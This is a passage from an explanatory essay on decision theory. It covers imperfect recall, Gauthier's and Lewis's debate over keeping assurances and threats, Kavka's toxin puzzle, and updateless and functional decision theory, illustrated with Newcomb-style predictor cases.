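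- **If he continues here**, he may be at the first junction, in which case he expects (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 4, or 2, from the rest of the trip. If he is at the second, he gets 1. His expected payoff is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, or 1.6.
- **If he exits here**, he gets 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second. His expected payoff is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4, also 1.6.

Since the two are equal, he cannot gain by departing from the plan. The apparent gain of 0.2 came from assuming that a driver at the first junction could also change what he does at the second.

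Piccione and Rubinstein's reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), asks why the driver should treat a change at this junction as a one-off when he will face identical circumstances at the next one. If he instead assumes that he will follow any new policy for the rest of the trip, the only policy he would never want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9. Judged from the bar, that policy is worth about 1.19, which is less than 4/3. Even at a junction, the driver could also ask which policy would be best for the whole trip, as updateless decision theories recommend in general. He would again choose to continue with probability 2/3.

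The puzzle gives less support to resolute choice than it might seem to. If Aumann and his co-authors are right, the driver can keep to the best plan without ever choosing against his preferences. Their test is like the one-step test for subgame perfection, but because the driver is forgetful, passing it no longer guarantees that larger changes to the strategy wouldn't improve it. Suppose the payoffs were 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both. A driver who always exits gets 1. If he continued just once, he would leave at the second exit and get 0, so he has no reason to change his move. He would get 2 by always continuing, but he can discover this only by comparing whole policies.

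*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how computers can solve larger problems of this kind. Solving any such problem means maximising a polynomial like 4*p* − 3*p*², usually with many more variables. Earlier work had shown that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect any fast method to work in every case. This is a practical problem for anyone who recommends choosing the best whole policy. Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, failed on all but tiny examples.

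Tewolde and colleagues therefore look for policies that the agent cannot improve by changing its action once, which they call causal decision theory equilibria. They built the first set of benchmarks for these problems and tested several methods on 61 examples. Some examples model tests of AI agents that cannot tell a simulation from the real world, and others model systems that must forget private information. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the expected payoff fastest. A family of methods called regret matching instead adds up how much better each action would have done than the current policy, and favours the actions with the highest totals. Regret matching was consistently faster, often by orders of magnitude, and found policies that were at least as good and often better.

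## Promises and threats: Gauthier's argument and Lewis's reply

A saver who breaks a resolution lets down only himself, but with a promise, someone else has to decide whether to rely on it before it falls due. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that anyone who reasons step by step will lose the benefits of making promises, and that this loss shows that such reasoning is flawed.

### The harvest

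In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) adapts a story from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both do better if they harvest together, but the neighbour will help only if he expects help in return. The farmer is about to sell his land and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he doesn't care what happens to the neighbour. The payoffs below come from a later example in the same article.

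| | Farmer | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| **Neighbour does not help** | 5 | 9 |
| **Neighbour helps, farmer helps in return** | 8 | 10 |
| **Neighbour helps, farmer does not** | 10 | 0 |

Once the neighbour has helped, the farmer gets 10 by doing nothing and 8 by returning the help. By backward induction he does nothing, so the neighbour stays at home and the farmer gets 5. Gauthier thinks that a farmer who reasons this way has misunderstood what his reasons are. His argument runs as follows:

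1. The farmer wants his life to go as well as possible. He gets 8 if the two help each other and 5 if he harvests alone.
2. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and the farmer is a poor liar, so the farmer will get help only if he sincerely assures the neighbour that he will return it.
3. To be sincere, the farmer must intend to help and believe that he will.
4. Suppose he thinks that a rational person always does what is best from that moment on, and he knows that he is rational. He then expects that he won't help.
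5. He therefore can't give the assurance, and he gets 5.

Gauthier concludes that this way of reasoning defeats its own aim. He thinks the farmer should compare whole courses of action, and should help because helping is part of the best course he can choose. Giving the assurance and then breaking it would be worth 10, but the farmer can't choose that course, because he can't sincerely give an assurance he already plans to break.

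The five steps are hard to fault if the farmer is as Gauthier describes him. The conclusion is more controversial, because it infers that keeping an assurance is rational from the fact that being able to give one is useful. Someone might say that the farmer has done as well as a rational person could, and that people who value their word, or who lie well, are luckier. Gauthier replies that being rational does not limit what a person can do the way being weak does. The farmer is able to help with the harvest, and only his view of his reasons stops him.

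The farmer also cannot care most about the plan this week and most about the saved effort later. If he knows that his reasons will change this way, he already knows that he won't help.

A more serious objection is that the farmer should try to convince himself that returning the help is rational, because the belief would be useful even though it is false. Gauthier, who suggests that Derek Parfit may hold this view, admits that it is consistent. But he thinks it depends on a mistaken parallel between action and belief. A useful belief can be false because truth doesn't depend on how people reason, but Gauthier denies that the rationality of an action is independent in the same way. In his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go best, counting the actions it makes possible as well as those it recommends. An action is rational if a rational way of deliberating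 supports it.

Defenders of separability think that actions can be judged independently, by what is best from now on. Gauthier has not refuted them. His argument will persuade people who think that correct reasoning should never leave anyone worse off by their own standards, but others will see the farmer's loss as bad luck.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) describes a case in which an intention alone earns a reward. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by ten tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

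The contract rules out ways of forcing yourself, such as hiring a hypnotist, or a hitman who will kill you if you don't drink. Kavka adds that nobody has received the offer before, or else that past winners drank less often than past losers, so you have no past record like the one in Newcomb's problem to suggest that drinking is good evidence of having won.

By tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Kavka argues that because you know this, you will find it very hard or impossible to form the intention tonight. He thinks of an intention as a disposition to act that is based on reasons for the act, so the million dollars can give you a reason to want the intention without enabling you to have it. Beliefs are similar, because a reward for believing something is not evidence that it is true.

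Gauthier thinks you should form the intention to drink the toxin and then drink it. He points out that, if it would persuade the billionaire, it would be worth paying to be tied to a couch overnight with a tube that would release the toxin into your mouth in the morning. Making up your mind to drink would achieve the same result without the uncomfortable night. He writes that it would be "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

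The couch example shows that it can be rational to make sure you will swallow the toxin. But someone tied to the couch has no choice to make in the morning, so the example doesn't settle whether a person who is free to refuse should drink.

### Which commitments to keep

Gauthier doesn't think people should keep every promise. Suppose someone promises to meet a friend no matter what, forgetting that they need the time to prepare for an important interview. If the meeting matters little, they should break the promise. But people should keep some promises that weren't the best they could have made. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50. If the buyer felt free not to pay whenever an offer turned out to be too generous, no seller who knew this would hand anything over.

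Gauthier's solution is to compare keeping the commitment with never having made one. Let *K* be how well the agent now expects its life to go if it keeps the commitment and otherwise does the best it can. Let *N* be how well it thinks its life would have gone if it had made no such commitment.

- If *K* is at least as great as *N*, the agent should keep to the commitment.
- If *K* is less than *N*, the commitment has proved foolish, and the agent should do whatever is best from now on.

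The buyer should pay if the object is worth $100 to him. The person with the toxin should drink it, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. The farmer should help his neighbour, because 8 is more than 5.

### Why Gauthier stopped defending failed threats

Ten years earlier, in 1984, Gauthier had applied a more permissive rule to nuclear deterrence. Suppose a country can probably prevent an attack by sincerely intending to retaliate, but would gain nothing from retaliating if the attack came. Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) had discussed such cases, in which it seems right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Gauthier argued that carrying it out would be rational. As MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) summarises his principle, it is rational to form an intention if having it gives the agent the highest expected utility,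 and the intended act is then rational too, provided that nothing has changed except that the threat has failed.

Gauthier's 1984 principle would justify fighting in the entry game if the threat to fight is likely enough to work. Suppose a sincere threat keeps the entrant out with probability *d*. The incumbent gets 2 if the threat works and 0 if it has to fight, so its expected payoff from threatening is 2*d*. Without a threat, the entrant comes in and the incumbent accommodates and gets 1. If *d* is more than one half, then under the principle the incumbent should make the threat, and should fight if the entrant comes in anyway.

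Under Gauthier's 1994 test, the incumbent should accommodate. The table compares the incumbent's position after a failed threat with the farmer's position after the neighbour has helped.

| Payoff to the committed party | Never having committed | Keeping the commitment | Going back on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Farmer, after the neighbour has helped** | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| **Incumbent, after the entrant has come in** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

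In both cases, going back on the commitment is the best choice at the time. But the farmer who keeps his word still does better than if he had never given it, while the incumbent that fights does worse than if it had never made a threat.

Gauthier thinks this difference is general. People give an assurance to reach a position where they will have to keep it, but they make a threat to avoid having to carry it out. In his example, two farmers live on the same lane, and one threatens to let it fall into disrepair unless the other keeps sharing the work. If the neighbour stops anyway, the farmer would rather maintain the lane alone than leave it unusable, so carrying out the threat would leave him worse off than if he had never made it.

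Gauthier had once thought that an agent whose threat failed had no reason to reconsider if they had allowed for that possibility from the start. By 1994 he thought that the agent always learns something new from the failure, namely that making the threat did not benefit them, however sensible it was. The farmer learns nothing comparable when the neighbour arrives to help, because the assurance was meant to achieve that.

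### The price of the new test

The 1994 test also rules out some promises that are worth making. Suppose that when the farmer gives his assurance, he doesn't know how much he will lose by keeping it. Mutual help will be worth 8 to him, as before, with probability 0.8, and 0 with probability 0.2. If the neighbour doesn't help, the farmer gets 5.

A firm promise to return the help has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0, or 6.4, which is more than the 5 the farmer would get without it. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise will give him 0, so by Gauthier's test he should break it. Since he knows this in advance, the only promise he can sincerely make is to return the help if he is lucky.

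That isn't enough for the neighbour, who gets 10 if the farmer returns the help and 0 if he doesn't. The limited promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the neighbour, but he can get 9 by working alone, so he refuses. The farmer gets 5 instead of an expected 6.4, and the neighbour gets 9 instead of 10.

Under Gauthier's 1984 principle, the farmer would have avoided this loss, because he would keep any promise that had been a good bet when he made it. Gauthier's remedy in 1994 was to let the test apply to policies as well as to single promises and threats. He describes a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. A single retaliation may cost the firm more than it brings in, even counting the effect on its reputation, but the firm may still be better off than if it had never had the policy.

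Suppose the incumbent faces ten entrants in ten towns and has a policy of threatening to fight all of them. Eight stay out and two come in. If the incumbent fights both, it gets 8 × 2, or 16. Without the policy, it would have accommodated all ten and got 10. It could get 17 by accommodating one of the two, but 16 is more than 10, so by Gauthier's test it should fight both. This holds even in the last town, where a chain store that cared only about its reputation would give in.

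The policy can't justify every threat. If a price war in one town would cost the incumbent 50, fighting there would wipe out its gains elsewhere and leave it far below 10. It should not fight, and because it knows this beforehand, it can't sincerely threaten to. Gauthier calls a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would be disastrous for the person who made it. He concludes that a rational agent can't sincerely make such a threat, even when it is very likely to work and offers the best prospects beforehand. He accepts that this limits his earlier defence of deterrence.

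Policies do not remove the original difficulty, however. If only three of the ten entrants had stayed out, the incumbent would get 6 by fighting the other seven, which is less than 10. It would then have to give up the policy partway through, although the policy may have been an excellent bet. Someone who only ever makes one threat has no other gains to offset its failure. The result also depends on which threats belong to the same policy, and Gauthier gives no rule for deciding that.

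Gauthier ends by conceding that no account of rationality can make an agent's choices look best from every point in time. The 1984 principle sometimes requires people to carry on with a plan they know has led to disaster, while the 1994 test sometimes rules out a commitment that would have protected them.

### Two acts and two verdicts

*Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (Lewis 1984) replies to a draft of Gauthier's defence of deterrence. David Lewis agreed with almost all of Gauthier's argument except the step from a rational intention to a rational act. He saw no need to derive the rationality of either from that of the other. He wrote: "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." Forming a sincere intention to retaliate is right if it is the best way to prevent an attack, but retaliating is wrong if it would only add useless harm.

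Gauthier argued that nobody could consistently accept a policy of deterrence and reject the acts it requires. Lewis answered that the two judgments are consistent because they are about different acts. Doing the right thing today may cause someone to do the wrong thing tomorrow, which is unfortunate but not contradictory.

Lewis applied this both to instrumental rationality, which is about serving one's ends, and to morality. He argued that the two questions coincide when the ends are good and the stakes are high enough. He also considered how to judge officers who adopt a willingness to carry out pointless massacres. If deterrence really required that willingness, they would be protecting their country, but they would also be prepared to do something monstrous. Lewis thought we could say both things about them without an overall verdict. He compared them to someone who trades his soul to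 the Devil for the salvation of seven others, becoming both a hero and a damned soul.

But Lewis thought actual nuclear deterrence was different. After an attack, a commander would know very little about how much of the country had survived, or whether a counterattack might disarm the enemy or end the war, so launching one might be the best gamble available. An intention to counterattack only if it seemed right would also be frightening enough to deter an enemy, so nobody needed to intend useless revenge. The commander of a British submarine who opens a letter of last resort faces the same uncertainty, whereas the incumbent in the entry game knows exactly what fighting will cost.

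Lewis's distinction implies that the farmer in the harvest case would be right to give a sincere assurance and wrong to keep it, at least if we consider only his own ends. Likewise, you would be right to form the intention to drink the toxin and wrong to drink it. Causal decision theorists say the same about cultivating a disposition to take one box.

### Whether the agent can form the intention

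Gauthier answers that someone who accepts Lewis's verdicts can't do what Lewis calls right. If the farmer thinks returning the help would be irrational, and he expects to be rational next week, he doesn't believe he will return it, so he can't sincerely say that he will.

Lewis discusses a version of this problem in a footnote. An intention seems to consist partly of a desire to do the intended act, so giving yourself the intention would also give you that desire. Acting on the intention would then satisfy a desire, which might seem to make the act rational. Lewis replies that the act would be rational only in a minimal sense if the new desire conflicted with everything else you wanted.

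Kavka accepts Lewis's verdicts but thinks they are hard to act on. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he argues that it can be right to form an intention to retaliate even though a rational and morally good person cannot form it. A vengeful person could, because they would want to retaliate, but a good person would have to corrupt themselves first.

Judged against Kavka's position, Gauthier's answer establishes that a clear-sighted agent can't follow Lewis's advice from beginning to end without changing in some way, and that Lewis doesn't explain how a rational person should bring about the change. It doesn't establish that keeping the commitment is rational, since one can agree that the farmer is unable to give the assurance and still think he would be wrong to keep it. To show that keeping it is rational, Gauthier needs his claim that a correct account of rationality would not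 defeat the agent's own aims. But by 1994 he had accepted an account that sometimes defeats them, because it prevents a rational agent from making an apocalyptic threat even when the threat would save her.

### Changing what one wants

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh thinks Gauthier's theories fail even by their own standard. In *Retaliation Rationalized* he develops an objection that Mark Vorobej had raised against the 1984 theory. The most useful disposition for a country to have before an attack is to retaliate, but once it has been attacked, the most useful disposition is not to. If an act is rational because it comes from the most useful disposition, the country should then change its disposition and not retaliate. It can foresee this, so it can't rationally intend to retaliate in the first place.

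MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, calls this the reversion problem and extends it to promises. Once the neighbour has finished helping, the farmer would gain by becoming someone who doesn't return help. Gauthier replied in correspondence that a farmer who would change never had the most useful disposition, because his assurances would be worthless. MacIntosh agrees that a lasting disposition would be more useful, but he denies that this gives the farmer a reason to keep it after the neighbour has gone home, since the farmer still wants what he wanted before.

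MacIntosh's solution is for the farmer to change what he wants. Before giving the assurance, he should come to care more about returning the help than about saving himself the effort. He can then sincerely promise to help, and he will want to keep the promise when the time comes. He will have no reason to change back, because by then he will judge everything by his new aims. MacIntosh applies the same solution to apocalyptic threats. A country that needs to deter an attack should come to prefer retaliation if the enemy attacks, while still preferring to minimise harm otherwise.

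MacIntosh replies to Lewis and Kavka that the agent should revise all of its preferences together, so that the new desire doesn't conflict with the rest. He also denies that this requires hypnosis or drugs. A rational person's beliefs change in response to evidence without any special technique, and he thinks a fully rational person's desires would change in the same way when the change would serve the person's original aims.

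Giving up a desire can be a way to satisfy it. MacIntosh points out that people make wills to benefit their families, although they will no longer want anything when the money arrives. They care that the thing they want will happen, even if they no longer want it by then. Someone who wants to prevent an attack could therefore have good reason to stop caring only about minimising harm, if that made an attack less likely.

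The comparison with belief helps MacIntosh less than it appears to. Evidence supports a belief by showing that it is likely to be true, whereas the usefulness of a new desire is more like a reward for holding a belief. Kavka's point about the toxin was that people can't respond to such rewards at will. If they could simply start wanting to drink the toxin, there would be no puzzle.

Even if people could change their aims this easily, MacIntosh would not have shown that it can be rational to act against one's payoffs. Like appointing a strict central banker, changing one's aims creates a game with different payoffs, in which the farmer prefers to help and the incumbent prefers to fight. An incumbent that still prefers a payoff of 1 to 0 would have no more reason to fight than before.

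### Looking back with regret

Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, starts from the importance of planning in everyday life. People settle on partial plans, fill in the details later and use them to coordinate with one another. Bratman thinks this gives plans some stability, but not enough to justify drinking the toxin. According to Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman rejects both sophisticated choice, because it gives too little weight to an earlier plan, and resolute choice of the kind McClennen defends, because it makes it too hard to change one's mind.

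Bratman instead argues that a person should keep to a plan they now want to abandon if they would later be glad they had kept it and would regret having given it up. On Tuesday the saver would rather spend his money, but on Wednesday he would probably regret it, so he should wait.

In the toxin case, by contrast, you won't regret refusing to drink, because the next day you will have a million dollars and no stomach pains. Bratman therefore agrees with Kavka that drinking would be irrational, and that a rational person who foresees this can't form the intention to drink. Hinchman, in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, finds this appeal to future regret a particularly compelling solution to the puzzle.

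Bratman's test explains why resisting temptation seems sensible and drinking the toxin seems mad, although both mean keeping to an earlier plan against a present preference. It is less clear why a later point of view should count for more than the one the person had when making the plan. Before midnight you would have been very glad to know that you were going to drink. The test is also no use to the farmer, who will look back from Florida on having received help without returning it and, since he doesn't care about his neighbour, feel no regret. The neighbour can foresee this, so he doesn't help with the harvest.

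## Choosing a whole policy: updateless and functional decision theory

Gauthier, McClennen and Bratman all begin with an agent who has made a plan or a promise, and ask when the agent should keep to it. Policy-level decision theories don't require an earlier plan. At each decision, the agent works out which policy would have been best from the start and follows that policy, even if the agent never adopted it.

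Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov developed updateless decision theory around 2009 in posts on the forum LessWrong, including Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents a closely related theory. Both theories came out of research on how an AI should make decisions.

### The act rule and the policy rule

Suppose an agent observes *o* and then has to choose. It could follow either of these rules:

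- **Act rule.** Choose the act *a* that maximises E[*u* | *o*, *a*], the expected payoff given the observation and the act.
- **Policy rule.** Choose the policy π that maximises E[*u* | π], the expected payoff under the agent's initial probabilities. Then do π(*o*), which is whatever π prescribes for *o*.

Evidential and causal decision theorists both follow the act rule, although they calculate the expected payoff differently.

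An agent that follows the policy rule can still respond to what it sees, because a policy can assign different acts to different observations. Dai gives the example of an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, a program outputs the probability that the next ball is red, and it earns a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The policy with the best average score is to output the proportion of red balls among those that remain, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An agent that updated on each draw would output the same probabilities.

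To see why the rules agree here, we can split the value of a policy into one term for each observation:

E[*u* | π] = Σ P(*o* | π) · E[*u* | *o*, π].

Suppose the policy has no effect on how likely each observation is, and the payoff after an observation depends only on what the policy prescribes for that observation. The agent can then maximise each term separately by choosing the best act after every observation with positive probability. In the urn example, the program's answers don't affect the draws, and its score for one answer doesn't depend on the others.

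A predictor can break either condition. It can make an observation more or less likely depending on what the agent would do after seeing it, or it can base the payoff after one observation on what the agent would have done after another.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a story by Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take him to the city for $1,000, which he would have to withdraw from a cash machine when they arrive. She can't force him to pay, but she can predict with 99 per cent accuracy whether he will, and she leaves him behind if she thinks he won't. Yudkowsky and Soares value his life at $1,000,000.

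Once he is in the city, he ends up with 1,000,000 if he keeps the money and 999,000 if he pays. By the act rule he keeps it, and the evidential and causal calculations agree. The policies compare differently:

- **Pay on arrival.** The driver takes him with probability 0.99, so the policy is worth 0.99 × 999,000, or 989,010.
- **Keep the money.** The driver takes him only if she misjudges him, so the policy is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000.

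He pays if he follows the policy rule. His policy affects how likely he is to reach the city, so he can't treat his arrival as fixed when he compares policies.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor, again 99 per cent accurate, puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If the agent sees two full boxes, taking both gives it $1,001,000 and taking only the second gives it $1,000,000, so by the act rule it takes both.

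If the second box is empty, the agent takes the $1,000 under either policy. A policy of leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are full is therefore worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. A policy of always taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The difference between the policies is 979,010, the same as for the hitchhiker. Adding $1,000 to every payoff in the hitchhiker's case turns it into this one. Yet many people think the hitchhiker should pay and the agent should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people judge the cases differently because of how they are presented, since a death in the desert is vivid and cheating a rescuer seems immoral. A person who would pay out of gratitude has different payoffs from the hitchhiker, who cares only about his life and his money.

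The policy rule also differs from evidential decision theory in the transparent version. An evidential theorist takes one box when the second box is opaque, but takes both when she can see the million. A predictor who knows this will usually leave the second box empty. A blindfold would raise her expected payoff from 11,000 to 990,000, so she would pay a great deal for one, while someone who follows the policy rule would have no use for it. Yudkowsky and Soares count the evidential theorist's willingness to pay against her theory, because a rational agent shouldn't expect free information to make it worse off.

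### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a harder case. A completely trustworthy predictor called Omega has tossed a fair coin. It tells you that the coin landed tails and asks you for $100. It adds that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. You will never meet Omega again, and paying will have no other effect.

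By the act rule you refuse, since you can only lose $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying after tails is worth

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950,

while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. By the policy rule you pay.

The hitchhiker who pays gets his life in return, because the driver would probably have left him behind if he weren't someone who would pay. The coin, in contrast, would have landed tails whatever your policy was. Paying Omega leaves you $100 poorer, and you would have gained only if the coin had landed heads. Someone could therefore agree that the hitchhiker should pay, because people who pay get rescued, and still refuse to pay Omega. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* describes cases like Omega's generally as ones where the agent's payoff depends on how it would respond to observations it didn't receive.

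The answer in this case also depends heavily on the initial probabilities. A reader of Nesov's post imagined another predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose you were bound to meet exactly one of them, and your initial probability of meeting the second predictor was *p*. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33 per cent. When Omega asks for the money, you know you haven't met the other predictor, but under the policy rule you still give that possibility its original weight.

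### No earlier act of commitment

If you had known about Omega's offer before the toss, you could have signed a contract that would cost you $1,000 if you refused to pay. Nesov rules this out by having you learn about the offer only after the coin has landed. Under the policy rule, you pay anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as an advantage, because commitment devices cost money and people have to foresee when they will need one. Their agent acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act, even though it never made the commitment.

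Gauthier's test, by contrast, applies only to commitments that someone has made, and the person who meets Omega hasn't made one. Even if you had promised to pay, under his 1994 test you should break the promise once the coin had landed tails, because keeping it would leave you $100 worse off than if you had never made it. You should keep it under his 1984 principle, since it was an excellent bet when you made it, but you would still have had to form the intention beforehand.

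Dropping this requirement lets the policy rule cover situations that nobody foresaw, but it also makes the rule harder to justify. Someone who agrees to a bet and loses owes the money partly because they agreed. You never agreed to a bet with Omega. You would have if it had asked, but people aren't usually bound by agreements they would have made but didn't.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes explaining the same recommendations as cooperation with one's past self, rather than as the output of a new theory of rational choice. Many readers may find this easier to accept, but it brings back McClennen's difficulty. If you care about cooperating with your past self, your payoffs should already include that concern, and if you don't, you still need a reason to pay.

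### Choosing an act without updating

Ignoring an observation when calculating expected payoffs is one change to the act rule, and choosing a whole policy is another. The first version of Dai's theory made only the first change. McAllister (2011) writes out both versions in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Let *E* be a complete course of events, *U*(*E*) its utility and *M* the probability the agent assigns to it.

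- **UDT1.** On receiving input *X*, choose the output *Y* that maximises Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) · *U*(*E*), where *M* is the probability of *E* if the agent responds to *X* with *Y*.
- **UDT1.1.** Choose the mapping *f* from inputs to outputs that maximises Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) · *U*(*E*), where *M* is the probability of *E* if the agent follows *f*. Then output *f*(*X*).

In both versions, the sum includes courses of events where the agent never receives *X*, such as the one where Omega's coin lands heads.

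Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would automatically produce the best policy. According to *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, he later found an apparent counterexample and added a step that optimises the whole policy. In a simple example of the problem, a coin toss determines whether the agent wakes up in a red or a green room, where it must press button A or B. A predictor pays it 10 if it would press different buttons in the two rooms, and nothing otherwise.

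Suppose the agent considers only which button to press in its current room and thinks it is equally likely to press either one in the other room. Both buttons are then worth 5. If it breaks ties alphabetically, it presses A in both rooms and gets nothing. An agent that compares whole policies finds two that are worth 10, "A in red, B in green" and the reverse. It can also break this tie alphabetically, because it will choose the same policy whichever room it wakes up in.

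*UDT1.01* compares the agent's possible selves to players who all have the same payoffs. Such players can still be stuck in a Nash equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another outcome, because none of them can do better by changing only their own move. The absent-minded driver who always takes the first exit can be stuck in the same way.

In the main definition of functional decision theory, the agent chooses one act at a time by considering what would follow if its decision procedure gave a particular output for the observation it has received. In footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, and that as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in some dilemmas with several agents. The difference doesn't matter for the hitchhiker, the transparent boxes or Omega's request, because in each case the choice is in dispute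 after only one observation.

Choosing a policy also isn't enough by itself. An agent that sees two full boxes and updates on this before ranking policies would find that the policy of taking both is better by $1,000. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) concludes that an agent must both choose a decision rule and stop conditioning on its observations in order to act as it would ideally have committed itself to act.

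The policy rule is also much harder to compute. Suppose an agent chooses between two acts ten times, and before each choice after the first it makes one of two observations. There are 1,023 histories after which it might have to choose, and backward induction deals with them one at a time. The policy rule has to choose among 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits. *UDT1.01* argues that no method can do much better in general than checking every policy, because a predictor could reward exactly one of them and punish all the others. A practical version would have to assume that the world contains only certain kinds of predictor.

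### What changes when the policy changes

To calculate E[*u* | π], the agent has to decide what else would change if its policy did. In functional decision theory, the agent imagines that its decision procedure gives a different output and that everything depending on that output changes too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, and illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly and add 6,288 to 1,048, both will show 7,336, although neither affects the other. A good predictor is like a second calculator working out the agent's decision.

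Correlation alone doesn't count as subjunctive dependence. Suppose a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent may avoid smoking because it would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional agent smokes, because whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of her decision. She would reject the reasoning of Nozick's would-be baseball player for the same reason. She can therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem without also trying to influence her genes through her choices.

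Someone could instead choose policies by their causal effects, but the best policy then depends on when the choice is made. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine a program that will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A causal reasoner choosing the program's policy before the copying would make it cooperate, because the choice would affect both players. After the copying, a causal reasoner would make it defect, because the choice would no longer affect the copy.

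*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) makes a similar point about agents whose genes determine whether they take one box or two. A causal theorist who compares policies during the agent's lifetime will still choose both boxes. To favour taking one box, she would have to imagine choosing the agent's genes before it was born. The instruction to use "initial" probabilities must therefore also specify what the policy can affect.

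Functional decision theory can handle the copied program because both copies run the same procedure, so a change in its output changes what both do. But a fixed procedure gives only one output for each input, so imagining a different output is like imagining that 6,288 and 1,048 add up to something else. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities, and they call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. They argue that people do this kind of reasoning reasonably well in practice, as when a mathematician considers what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false.

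Soares and Fallenstein show how this can go wrong in a formal version of updateless decision theory, which searches for a proof that a policy leads to a good outcome. In one example, a program always outputs "Low", and the payoffs are 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". Because the program never outputs "Medium", the statement "if it outputs Medium, the payoff is 3" is true in ordinary logic, where anything follows from a false assumption. The search can therefore identify "Medium" as the best policy, although "High" has a higher payoff.

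The usual examples specify how accurate the predictor is, so it is clear what the agent should imagine. An incumbent facing a real competitor would have to judge how much the competitor's move depends on the incumbent's policy, and these theories don't yet provide a general method for that.

### Where the theories depart from subgame perfection

Choosing whole policies doesn't by itself give the incumbent a reason to fight. If its policy has no effect on the entrant's chance of entering, accommodating does better than fighting when that chance is positive and equally well when it is zero.

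In general, if the other players' strategies are fixed at *s\*₋ᵢ*, the best policy is the one that maximises

*uᵢ*(π, *s\*₋ᵢ*).

Nash equilibrium places this condition on each player's strategy, so a policy of fighting can satisfy it only when the entrant is certain to stay out.

The policy-level theorist's extra payoff comes from letting the other players' moves vary with the policy. If *r*(π) stands for what the others do when the agent's policy is π, the agent maximises

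*uᵢ*(π, *r*(π)).

If the other players always make their best reply to the agent's policy, choosing a whole policy gives the agent the same payoff as a leader who can commit in advance. An incumbent whose policy the entrant can read gets 2 by being ready to fight, the same payoff it would get by signing a contract to fight.

The same difference appears in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Suppose we model the predictor as a player who moves first and wants its forecast to be right. By backward induction, the agent would take both boxes if they were full, so the predictor leaves the second box empty. Even a Nash equilibrium can't have the predictor fill the box and the agent leave the $1,000 behind, because the agent would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes with the predictor's move held fixed. The hitchhiker's payment and the farmer's help with the harvest can't be part of a Nash equilibrium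 for the same reason.

Backward induction would select the same policy as the policy rule if the game tree began with a move that visibly bound the agent to that policy. Policy-level theorists think an agent that isn't bound should act as though it were.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

Suppose the entrant in the original entry game predicts the incumbent's policy correctly with probability *q* and stays out only when it predicts a fight. The incumbent's expected payoff is then 2*q* from a policy of fighting and 2 − *q* from a policy of accommodating, so fighting is better when *q* is above 2/3. If *q* is 0.9, a fighter averages 1.8 and an accommodator averages 1.1. But one fighter in ten still faces an entrant, and following its policy gives it 0 when accommodating would give it 1. Critics of functional decision theory use a case with much higher stakes, in which an agent who follows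 the theory and is predicted incorrectly takes a box that contains a bomb.

The threshold rises with the cost of fighting. If the incumbent gets *D* when the entrant stays out, *A* when it accommodates and *F* when it fights, fighting is the better policy when

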